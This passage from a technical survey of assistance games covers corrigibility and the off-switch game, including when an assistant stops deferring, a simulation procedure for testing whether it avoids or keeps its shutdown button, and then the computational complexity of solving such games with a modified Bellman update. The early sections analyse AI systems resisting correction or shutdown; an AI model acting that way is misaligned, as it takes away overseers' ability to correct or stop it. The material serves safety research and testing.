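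Milli and colleagues use the first property to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten rounds in their simulation, and checks how often it would have followed each order had that order been the first it received. If the share is well below 100 per cent, it keeps obeying permanently. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Carey points out that the test needs an accurate model of the actions themselves. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one, would predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial and then do harm indefinitely.

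### Whether a rational assistant wants to learn

The theorem also depends on assumptions about how the assistant reasons. It resembles I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Neth notes that Good's proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that have no precise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general. An agent that thinks there is any chance it will update wrongly will face some decision in which it should refuse to learn.

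In the off-switch game itself, this objection has little force while the human is perfectly rational. Deferring then earns the larger of U and 0 in every case, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to avoid it. The objection applies once the human can err. Suppose an agent starts from the worst outcome and weights each possible improvement by the square of its probability. At p = 0.6, it defers only while e is below about 26 per cent, instead of 40 per cent. Above that, it switches itself off, which is a fairly safe failure.

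Neth's second objection is that the assistant may misunderstand her answer. Suppose it mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, with probability f. In the first hotel example, asking is then worth 18 − 26f, so the assistant asks as long as f is below 31 per cent. In the second, asking is worth 40.5 − 41f, so the assistant stops asking once f exceeds 1.2 per cent. A speech recogniser could easily be that unreliable. These objections show that the guarantee can fail, but Neth doesn't estimate how often real systems would meet any of these conditions.

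### Securing correction by other means

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. It should override the rest of the system, which should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Obedience would then no longer have to follow from what the assistant believes about the goal. Carey considers such a design feasible but doesn't supply one. Part of the difficulty is general. Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

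Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, drops the condition that the human and the assistant share one reward. The assistant instead maximises a weighted sum of five terms, for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The deference term is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off, whatever the assistant believes about the goal. Its weight α₁ must satisfy

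α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

where α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truth, side effects and the task, and B is the largest possible task reward. With B = 1 and weights of 10, 6, 5 and 1, waiting gains 20, while the other three terms together can change by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19. The assistant therefore always waits, even if it is certain of the goal and thinks the human is wrong.

This answers the problem of fully updated deference but sacrifices some reward, as Milli and colleagues describe. At p = 0.95 and e = 10 per cent, constant waiting earns 0.85 instead of 0.90. In Garber and colleagues' example with legacy and modern code, it earns 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi proves that corrigibility doesn't imply benefit to the human, and secures both only by also assuming that the human switches the assistant off whenever she expects that to be better and that being off does no harm on average.

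Designers would have to learn the five terms from data, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. In a single round, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error. The result for many rounds is of little use for assistants that plan ahead, because it requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. One of these margins is always smaller than α₄, and M is always larger than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for less than 1.3 per cent of its value, and each further step would multiply the bound on the probability of failure by more than nine.

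### A test procedure

A designer can find out when an assistant stops accepting correction by running it in simulation on tasks with known goals, including some in which the human should stop it.

1. Vary the prior. Start with the true goal likely and make it steadily less so. Lazarski and Fisac found a block-building task in which no single human action could correct a literal assistant once the true goal's prior fell below one third. Include runs with a deliberate fault, such as a reversed sign in the reward.
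2. Vary the human's error rate from 0 to 50 per cent, and separately vary the rate that the assistant assumes. The assumed rate determines when it defers, and the actual rate determines what that costs. Count good actions she blocks and bad actions she approves separately.
3. Vary the evidence. Give the order to stop after 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 earlier observations, and repeat the test with misleading observations and with sources other than the human.
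4. Give the assistant a way to avoid the button, once at a slight cost and once with a slight gain.
5. In each run, record whether it asked before acting, whether it obeyed the order and whether it kept the button within reach. An assistant can pass one of these checks and fail another.

For each level of the assistant's confidence, the designer can then plot the highest human error rate at which it still defers, and compare the result with the calculated limit, which is 1 − p when the stakes are equal. If the assistant stops deferring at a lower error rate than the limit, it may be overestimating the human's errors or the cost of asking, or gaining something from staying on. If it stops at the limit, the remaining risk is misplaced confidence, which the designer can measure using the runs with faults and misleading evidence.

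If an assistant accepts correction in all 300 test runs, its refusal rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This result also applies only to runs of the length tested. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a fixed number of steps is feasible.

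## Working out how large the planning problem is

Once the designer has settled the goals, the prior, the observations and the human model, the next step is to compute the assistant's policy. Small additions to a game can make this infeasible. With three actions per player, going from two recipes to six multiplies the options at each step by 81. A designer should therefore work out the size of the problem before choosing a solver. That size depends on |S|, |Θ|, |Aᴴ|, |Aᴿ| and the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the solver plans.

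If the assistant knew the goal, the game would be a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP with no hidden state. A single planner could choose both players' actions from |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ| combinations, and the computing time would grow only polynomially with the size of the game. The real game is harder, by an amount that depends on whether the designer treats it as a Dec-POMDP, a coordinator POMDP, or an assistance POMDP, in which the human's policy is fixed in advance.

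### Two players with separate information

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, and in the worst case any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time. For a problem of size n = 5, 2ⁿ is 32, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion.

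Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. Two agents each learn the position of a square on a large grid, one binary digit at a time, and neither sees the other's digits. Each then chooses a tile for its square. They lose reward if they choose different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. A position on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 takes only 20 digits, but each agent needs a tile ready for each of about a million squares, and all these choices have to fit together.

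A CIRL game avoids this because the goal is its only private information.

### The reduction, step by step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove Theorem 1 with a method from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) introduce this method with a small example in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. Two controllers see one shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A strategy for one controller assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits it might see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs to compare.

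The planner has fewer pairs of rules to compare if it handles each value of the shared bit separately. For each value, a controller only needs a rule that turns its private bit into an action. There are four such rules, which gives 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit and 32 in total. If only one controller had a private bit, as in CIRL, the same method would reduce the number of pairs from 64 to 16.

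The reduction of a CIRL game takes this idea through many rounds:

1. Separate what both players know from what only one knows. Both know the prior, the current state and all past actions. Only the human knows θ.
2. Imagine a coordinator who knows only what both players know. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a decision rule δ: Θ → Aᴴ, which lists an action for every possible goal. In the two-recipe cooking game, the first instructions might be "prepare meat" for the assistant and "take tomatoes for soup, wait for a sandwich" for the human.
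3. The human looks up her own goal in the rule and takes the action listed there. The coordinator sees this action and rules out every goal for which the rule lists a different one. If she waits, she wants a sandwich.
4. Check that the coordinator faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ). This pair and the current instructions determine the reward, the human's action and the probabilities of the next state, so nothing earlier needs to be stored. In the cooking game, two rounds produce at most four units of three ingredients. That makes 35 possible states of the kitchen and, with two recipes, 70 hidden states.
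5. Translate between the two problems. After any shared history, the human's policy amounts to a decision rule and the assistant's to a single action, so the coordinator can issue exactly these. In the other direction, the coordinator's instructions depend only on shared information, so each player can work them out alone. The total reward is the same either way.

Because of the last step, nobody has to build a coordinator, although the players still have to agree on the policy beforehand. The corollary about beliefs also follows, because any POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief, and the coordinator and the assistant have the same belief about θ, since they have seen the same things.

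This reduction is lost when observations are private, as the section on observation explained. The LessWrong essay *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a variant in which the human's belief was hidden from the robot. The hidden information therefore had far more dimensions than in CIRL, and the optimal robot policy was hard to compute.

### Where the cost went

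The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small, but it gives the coordinator many more actions. A decision rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each of |Θ| goals, so Malik and colleagues count

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

actions for the coordinator. With three actions for each player, this gives:

| Possible goals | Decision rules for the human | Actions for the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
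| 4 | 81 | 243 |
| 6 | 729 | 2,187 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 177,147 |

The rule has to specify what the human would do for every goal she might have, because the coordinator doesn't know which one she has. Waiting shows that she wants a sandwich only if the rule tells her to do something else when she wants soup.

In this formula, the count grows much faster with the human's actions than with the assistant's. With six goals, doubling the assistant's actions from three to six doubles the count, while doubling the human's multiplies it by 2⁶ = 64. A designer who needs a smaller problem should therefore first look for human actions to merge. For example, picking up the bread with the left hand and picking it up with the right may not need to be separate actions.

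Exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so Malik and colleagues conclude that the plain reduction works only for very small games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging" for this reason. The modified Bellman update, covered in the next section, removes the decision rules from the search.

### What stays hard in any POMDP

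Even without the decision rules, the planner has to find a good action for every belief that might arise. The players can see the state, so the belief covers only the goals. A belief over |Θ| goals has |Θ| − 1 dimensions because its probabilities add up to 1. If the planner rounds probabilities to whole percentages, there are 101 possible beliefs with two goals, about 177,000 with four and about 97 million with six.

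Exact solvers avoid such a grid by comparing conditional plans. A conditional plan specifies the next action and what to do after each possible response from the human. Its value at a belief is the average of its values under the different goals, weighted by the probability of each goal. A solver can therefore discard any plan that is not the best at any belief. Suppose one plan has a value of 1 if the human wants a sandwich and 0 if she wants soup, and another has the reverse values. The solver can discard a third plan with a value of 0.4 in either case, because at every belief one of the first two has a value of at least 0.5.

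Before any such pruning, the number of plans grows extremely fast. If Nₕ is the number of plans for h steps and |A| is the number of actions available to the planner, then

N₁ = |A| and Nₕ = |A| × (Nₕ₋₁)^|Aᴴ|,

because a plan needs a continuation for each human action. With three actions per player and two goals:

| Steps | Plans if the planner chooses only the assistant's action | Plans for the coordinator |
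|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 81 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 1,594,323 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |

These figures assume that the actions alone determine the next state. If chance also affects it, a plan has to branch on the new state as well.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, but the known exact algorithms for these POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues contrast this with the doubly exponential time that a Dec-POMDP probably needs.

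An algorithm can solve a CIRL game with a short horizon using a polynomial amount of memory, even though the coordinator has a long list of actions. It tries the decision rules one at a time and reuses the same memory. This takes a long time, but the number of actions does not raise the game's complexity back to NEXP.

With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given reward. Discounting makes this less of a problem in practice, because a planner can ignore the distant future with a known limit on the error. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total. But listing every conditional plan for 44 steps is infeasible, so the planner still needs approximation.

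### Fixing the human's policy

The planner also doesn't need decision rules if the designer fixes a human policy π(aᴴ | s, θ) in advance and solves only for the assistant's best response. Laidlaw and colleagues call this problem an assistance POMDP and credit Shah and colleagues with showing, in 2020, that it is an ordinary single-agent POMDP. The hidden states are still the |S| × |Θ| pairs, but the planner chooses among only |Aᴿ| actions, three in the example above, however many goals there are.

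The idea is older than CIRL. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) define a hidden-goal MDP, in which a person follows a known policy that need not be optimal, and the assistant knows everything except her goal. They prove that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete for short horizons, even when the environment is deterministic, because the person's behaviour can be random, which is enough to reproduce the chance events of any POMDP.

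| | Dec-POMDP | Coordinator POMDP | Assistance POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Anything that only one player sees | The goal | The goal |
| What the planner chooses at each step | A rule for each player, covering everything that player may have seen | A decision rule and an assistant action | An assistant action |
| Options per step (six goals, three actions each) | Grows with the private histories | 2,187 | 3 |
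| Worst case, short horizon | NEXP-complete | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Does the human adapt to the assistant? | Yes | Yes | No |

Fixing the human's behavior makes the problem smaller, but the human in the model no longer adapts to the assistant. If the designer models her as an expert acting alone, she will never wait to signal that she wants a sandwich, and the assistant will not expect her to. The cooking simulations described earlier show how many wrong meals this can cause. The planner will also assign no value to helping her teach, for example by showing her the assistant's belief, because in the model she acts the same whatever she is shown.

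A fixed human policy can include some reactions if the state includes whatever the human reacts to. If she responds to the assistant's last action, there are |S| × |Aᴿ| × |Θ| hidden states. The pedagogic human H2 from the levels of reasoning also fits, because she responds to a literal assistant's belief, which anyone can compute from the history. But she keeps teaching that literal assistant even if the real one understood her several steps ago.

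The designer can also alternate between solving for the assistant against a fixed human and solving for the human against that assistant, until neither policy changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their theorem justifies methods of this kind that track only the assistant's belief. Nayyar and colleagues point out that such a procedure ends with two policies that neither player can improve alone, which in general are not the best pair. The lava game in the first section gives an example of a pair that this procedure would fail to improve.

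### Worst cases and actual games

A completeness result shows that some games in the class are very hard, but a particular cooking game may not be one of them. Fern and Tadepalli describe the games in their proof as "quite pathological". In those games, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until the end, when it is too late to help. In the two-recipe cooking game, by contrast, the first action can reveal the person's goal, and the rest of the game is then an ordinary MDP.

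They also study a simpler kind of assistance, in which the assistant can make one of the person's possible next actions easier, such as by opening a door for her. If she considers that action good, she takes it and saves some effort. Otherwise she ignores the help and loses nothing. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule comes close to optimal. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit what she has done so far, and helps with the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by the prior.

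Each time she ignores a suggestion, the remaining goals lose at least half of their total prior probability. If the suggested action suited goals with at least half of that probability, ignoring it rules them all out. If it suited goals with less than half, so does every other action, including the one she takes instead, and only the goals suited to that action remain. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant therefore makes at most ten wrong suggestions, however long the task lasts. For other priors, the average number of wrong suggestions is at most the entropy of the prior in bits.

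Other kinds of structure can help even more. Lazarski and Fisac describe a class of games that take no more computation than they would if the goal were known. But even short games can be hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that even when each round stands alone, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best achievable reward in the long run, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers doubt.

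Without solving the game, a designer can estimate how much a better planner could gain. The designer first solves the MDP for each goal as if the assistant knew it, then averages the results over the prior to get an upper bound on what any policy pair can earn. Simulating a simple assistant shows how far it falls below that bound. In the office-supplies example, the gap between expert demonstration and full knowledge of θ is only about 0.4 per cent, so a planner that needs more computation would hardly be worth running. If the gap is large, the designer can check how many human actions the assistant needs to identify the goal, and how much of the reward is still available by then.

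## Solving the game with the modified Bellman update

Most of the coordinator's options at each step are decision rules that the human would never follow. At the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, Malik and colleagues presented a way to leave these rules out of the search. Once a planner has specified how the assistant will respond to each human action, it can directly compute the human's best action for each goal, so it only has to search over the assistant's responses.

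### Conditional plans and α-vectors

The method modifies value iteration, which starts at the last step of a POMDP and works backwards, building longer conditional plans from shorter ones. A conditional plan for the assistant is a pair σ = (aᴿ, v), where aᴿ is the action the assistant takes now and v(aᴴ) is the plan it follows next if the human takes action aᴴ. In the cooking game, one plan is to prepare meat now, then tomatoes if the human prepares tomatoes and bread otherwise.

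The α-vector of a plan lists the total reward the plan earns from each state under each goal. To value the plan at a belief b, the planner averages over the goals:

value of σ = Σ_θ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ).

The α-vector itself doesn't depend on the belief, so the planner computes it once and can then value the plan at any belief.

A Bellman update computes a plan's α-vector from those of the plans that may follow it. If the human follows a fixed policy π, the update is

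α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ π(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over her actions aᴴ and the next states s′, and α_v(aᴴ) is the α-vector of the plan that follows aᴴ. This is the update for an assistance POMDP.

### Computing her best response

If the human adapts to the assistant, the designer can't write down π in advance, because her best action depends on a plan that the algorithm is still looking for. But value iteration works backwards, so by the time it evaluates σ, it already has the α-vectors of every plan that could follow. The human knows her goal, sees the state and, by assumption, knows the assistant's plan. Action aᴴ is therefore worth

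Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

to her, summed over the next states. A rational human takes the action with the highest value, which gives the modified update of Malik and colleagues:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ), with the maximum over aᴴ.

This form of the update applies when the reward depends only on the state and the goal. If the reward also depends on the players' actions, the immediate reward belongs inside the maximum. If chance affects the next state, v has to depend on that state too.

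The planner now chooses among |Aᴿ| actions at each step. With six goals and three actions per player, it has 3 options instead of the coordinator's 2,187.

### Two worked examples

In the game with the red and blue buttons, the human presses a button and the assistant then hands her an object, which earns a reward of 1 if it is the one she wants. At the last step, the two plans are handing over the red object, with α-vector (1, 0), and handing over the blue object, with α-vector (0, 1). The first entry is the reward if the human wants red, and the second is the reward if she wants blue.

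One step earlier, the assistant waits for her to press a button, so a plan only has to specify what it does after each. Suppose it follows the colour of the button. If she wants red, pressing red is worth 1 and pressing blue is worth 0, and the larger value is 1. The same holds with the colours reversed if she wants blue. With no discounting, the four plans compare as follows:

| After red button | After blue button | She wants red | She wants blue | Average |
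|---|---|---|---|---|
| red object | blue object | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue object | red object | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red object | red object | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| blue object | blue object | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The coordinator would have combined each of these plans with four decision rules for the human, which makes 16 combinations instead of four.

The two best plans have identical α-vectors, so a planner that removes duplicates keeps one of them arbitrarily. The update doesn't help the human find out which one the planner kept.

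In the two-recipe cooking game, one plan is for the assistant to prepare meat and then bread, whatever the human does. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. After her first action, she has one more move:

| Her first action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| waits | 1 (she adds bread) | 0 |
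| bread | 1 (she then waits) | 0 |
| tomatoes | 0 | 1 (she adds tomatoes) |
| meat | 0 | 0 |

The largest value in each column is 1, so this plan always leads to the right meal, even though the assistant ignores everything she does. Her wait, which Malik and colleagues describe as pure signalling, carries information that the team doesn't need here, because both recipes contain meat and bread and she can supply the rest herself. The team needs signals when no fixed sequence of assistant actions suits every recipe.

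### Why the update loses nothing

The planner can choose the human's action separately for each goal because the conditional plan already fixes the assistant's response to every action. For a given plan, what she would do under one goal therefore has no effect on what she earns under another. What the assistant infers from bread does depend on what she would have done if she had wanted something else, but the planner accounts for this later, when it compares plans.

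In symbols, with s and σ fixed,

max over δ of Σ_θ b(θ) Q(δ(θ); θ) = Σ_θ b(θ) × max over aᴴ of Q(aᴴ; θ).

Searching through every decision rule δ, as on the left side, gives the same total as choosing the best action for each goal separately, as on the right. With six goals and three actions, the left side requires comparing 729 rules, while the right side requires only 18 values.

The planner also discards plans that are not the best at any belief, which must be safe too. Suppose the best plan continues with a discarded plan after the assistant sees bread. At the assistant's new belief, some remaining plan is at least as good. If the planner switches to that plan and the human's actions stay the same, the expected reward can't fall. If she then adjusts to the new plan, that can't lower it either, because she maximises the same reward. In a shorter proof, Malik and colleagues argue that because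 of the maximum, no backup removes her optimal action, so the best policy remains at the end.

They also prove that the update reduces the time and memory for a single step by a factor of order |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. To measure the saving, they timed both versions of exact value iteration on cooking games with two ingredients, where each player has three actions:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
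|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The modified version was about 63 times faster with two recipes and about 3,500 times faster with three. The theorem gives factors of only 9 and 27 because it compares single steps that start from the same set of later plans, and the reduction compounds over several steps. Before any pruning, a game with two steps and two recipes has 9⁴ = 6,561 times fewer plans under the modified update. Pruning removes many of the extra plans, which probably explains why the measured speed-up with two recipes lies between 9 and 6,561.

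### A human who makes mistakes

The same calculation works for a human who doesn't always pick the best action. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her actions:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ π_H(aᴴ | Q) × Q(s, aᴴ, σ; θ).

Here π_H is a choice rule that turns the values of all the human's actions into probabilities. In the button example, the right button is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 2 presses the right one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The plan that follows the button's colour is then worth 0.88 under either goal, still well above 0.5.

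In 2017, Fisac and colleagues solved games with a Boltzmann-rational human using a grid of beliefs. The newer modified Bellman update allows the human to follow any choice rule that depends on Q, such as picking the best action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

The designer must know this rule, and the human's choice must depend on action values that take the assistant's whole plan into account. The later α-vectors already include the human's errors, so the model also assumes that she allows for her own future mistakes. It doesn't fit a human who looks only one step ahead, or who is wrong about what the assistant will do after she presses each button. It also doesn't fit a human who ignores the assistant altogether, but that case is easier to handle because her policy is fixed and the ordinary update applies.

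### Does the optimality proof still hold?

The proof relies on the maximum, so it doesn't cover the noisy version. The noisy update still computes the right value for any given plan, so in a finite game, a planner that compared every plan would find the best one. The difficulty comes from pruning, which the published algorithm does at every step.

Suppose the human picks an ingredient with β = 2. The right one leads to a good meal worth 1. The wrong one leads to a poor meal, worth 0.1 if the assistant serves it and 0 if it throws the meal away. Throwing food away is never better than serving it, so the planner discards that option. But the human's error rate depends on what a mistake would cost her:

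| Assistant's plan | She errs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Serves any meal | 14.2% | 0.872 |
| Serves only the good meal | 11.9% | 0.881 |

The best plan uses the discarded option. This couldn't happen with a perfectly rational human, because a better continuation never lowers the maximum. The best plan also requires the assistant to commit to it in advance. Once the human has made the mistake, serving the poor meal would be better, and an assistant that recomputed its plan at every step would serve it.

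The loss here is only 0.009, and a designer can check whether the problem can arise. Raising an action's value lowers the Boltzmann average only if that value is more than 1/β below the average. In the cooking game all action values lie between 0 and 1, so this can't happen at β = 1, though it can at β = 5. Malik and colleagues simulated humans with both values of β.

Convergence is a further problem in games without a fixed end. The standard proof that value iteration converges relies on each update shrinking the difference between any two sets of values by at least the factor γ. This works because the maximum is a non-expansion, meaning that if no input changes by more than some amount, neither does the output. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong with the Boltzmann average, which lacks this property. At β = 2,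 for example, changing the values of two actions from 1 and 0 to 1.1 and −0.1 raises the average from 0.881 to 1.000, a change of 0.119 even though each value changed by only 0.1.

Their counterexample is a decision problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98. For a range of β, value iteration with the Boltzmann average can reach either of two solutions, depending on where it starts. At β = 16.55, a learning algorithm that uses the Boltzmann rule never settled on stable values. The example shows that convergence needs its own proof, but because it has no second player, it doesn't show that a particular assistance game will have these problems.

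A designer can avoid both problems by modelling the human as someone who chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise picks the best action. The average action value under this model never falls when one action's value rises, and Asadi and Littman note that this average is a non-expansion. They also propose a replacement for the Boltzmann average that amounts to choosing a different β in each state. These mathematical properties don't show whether either rule describes real people.

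### Planning for a sample of beliefs

Exact value iteration searches for plans that are best at any possible belief. Point-based value iteration saves time by keeping at most one α-vector for each belief in a chosen set B. The algorithm in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) alternates between updating these vectors and adding new beliefs to B. A full update takes only polynomial time.

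Malik and colleagues adapted this method by computing the human's action values inside each update. They gave both versions one hour. With three or four ingredients, both reached the highest possible value, 0.9025. With five, the standard version scored 0, while the modified one reached the maximum, as it did with six and seven. In a comparison with four recipes, the modified version scored 0.679 and the standard one 0.451. The maximum equals 0.95², so the reward was probably 1, discounted by 0.95 over two steps. If so, the modified version made the right meal about three quarters of the time and the standard one about half the time.

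The theory limits how far the result can be from the optimum. If no reachable belief is further than ε from the nearest belief in B, the error is at most

(R_max − R_min) × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. Total rewards always lie between R_min/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so no policy can be further from optimal than the distance between these limits. The bound therefore says nothing unless ε is smaller than 1 − γ.

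At γ = 0.95, the bound only starts to be informative when every reachable belief is within ε = 0.05 of one in the set, measured by summing the absolute differences in each goal's probability. Covering all beliefs that closely takes at least 20 points with two goals, about 3,200 with four and about 400,000 with six. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the possible range would require an ε ten times smaller.

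But the assistant may never reach most of these beliefs. If the human is perfectly rational and follows a known rule, each action only eliminates some goals and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. With six goals, the assistant can reach at most 2⁶ − 1 = 63 beliefs, and a set that contains all of them has ε = 0. A noisy human's actions shift the odds by different amounts, so the number of reachable beliefs can keep growing as the game gets longer.

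The proof of the bound is also less secure for a noisy human. Pineau and colleagues apply the same update to approximate and exact values, and rely on the update shrinking the difference between them. Malik and colleagues extend this argument by treating each update as part of an ordinary POMDP whose state includes the later plans, which fixes the human's behaviour within one update. But a noisy human behaves differently under the approximate plans than under the exact ones, so the comparison needs a further argument that their proof doesn't include.

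### Searching by simulation

For larger games, Malik and colleagues adapted partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which estimates the value of each action by simulating many random continuations of the game. It stores the results in a tree, with a branch for each sequence of actions, and mostly explores branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Each available action adds branches to the tree, so the coordinator's many decision rules are a serious problem for POMCP.

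The modified version removes the decision rules from the tree. For each human action, it keeps a separate running estimate of the reward under each goal. In each simulation, it draws a goal from the assistant's belief, then picks the human's action using the estimates for that goal, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

In a game with four ingredients and four recipes, the modified version reached a value of 0.631 ± 0.221 after 30,000 samples. Standard POMCP reached 0.429, and FV-POMCP, a variant for teams whose members see each other's actions, reached 0.511. The results varied a lot, and the modified version's range overlaps with those of both alternatives. Its advantage was clearer with six or seven ingredients, where only the modified version solved the problem within 30,000 samples.

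Malik and colleagues also prove that the modified search converges to the optimal value as the number of samples goes to infinity. They argue that every human action is tried infinitely often, so its estimated value becomes correct, leaving an ordinary POMDP. This argument is open to doubt because the value of the human's actions depends on how the assistant responds, and the assistant's best response depends on which actions she takes for which goals. Exact value iteration avoids this circularity by computing her response to each assistant plan separately, whereas the search tree keeps only one running average for each action and goal.

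For example, suppose there are two equally likely goals, and the human can press a button, which reduces the shared reward by 0.2. The assistant then either guesses the goal, earning 1 if right and −5 if wrong, or does nothing, earning 0. If the human presses the button only for the first goal, the assistant can always guess correctly, and they earn 0.9 on average. The exact update finds this plan. A tree search may start with the human pressing the button equally often for both goals. A press then reveals nothing about the goal, and a guess earns −2 on average, so the assistant does best by doing nothing. Since pressing then only reduces the reward, the human has no reason to press more often for one goal than for the other. The search could settle on the human never pressing and the assistant doing nothing, which earns 0, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

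### What remains expensive

The largest cooking game that Malik and colleagues mention solving had about 10¹⁰ states. Pineau and colleagues describe exact planning as apparently infeasible beyond a few dozen states and tested their method on problems with about a thousand. These figures are not directly comparable because both players in the cooking game can see the whole kitchen, and the assistant is uncertain only about the recipe. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of how hard the game is.

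The number of conditional plans matters more. With three actions per player, it grows from the 1.6 million plans for three steps in the previous section to about 10¹⁹ for four. Pruning helps but adds computation, since checking whether a plan is ever the best requires solving an optimisation problem with a variable for each state and a constraint for each of the other plans. Pineau and colleagues report that with good pruning, the number of plans often appears to grow exponentially with the number of steps, instead of doubly exponentially.

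The human's actions are still in the exponent as well. A new recipe only makes each α-vector longer, but a new ingredient gives both players another action, and every plan needs a branch for each human action. With n ingredients, each player has n + 1 actions, and there are (n + 1)ⁿ⁺² plans for two steps:

| Ingredients | Plans for two steps, before pruning |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 15,625 |
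| 7 | about 134 million |

The timings show the same pattern. Exact planning took 0.07 seconds with two recipes and 0.31 seconds with six, while adding a third ingredient raised the time to five seconds. The standard update didn't finish the three-ingredient game in two hours.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same idea for games in which the human acts once and the assistant responds. They pair each assistant policy with the human's best response, which leaves only the |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| assistant policies to search. If the assistant has three actions, there are 27 policies when the human has three actions and about 3.5 billion when she has 20. Their hardness result from the previous section applies even though the human's best response is easy to compute.

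Movement tasks reach this limit quickly. In a second test by Malik and colleagues, a human steers a Mars rover for part of the day, and the rover collects rocks on its own for the rest without knowing which kinds she values. Each human action is a complete route, so she has 4 possible actions if she steers for one step, 16 for two and 1,024 for five. The standard methods ran out of memory as soon as the rover could move more than one step on its own. The modified search handled two steps for each player within two hours.

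The same limits affected the pilot study with human participants. Malik and colleagues wanted to vary the length of the task, but they could solve longer games only with POMCP, whose solutions might not be optimal. They therefore kept every game to two steps.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) write that planning over beliefs is still too slow for an assistant that has to compute its strategy while it works, even with an exponential improvement over the plain reduction. Malik and colleagues (2018) also described themselves as "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world, which is continuous and has many dimensions. An α-vector needs an entry for every state and goal, and a plan needs a branch for every human action, so both would be infinitely large if the human could, for example, turn a steering wheel to any angle.

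## Restricting the game to get fast algorithms with proofs

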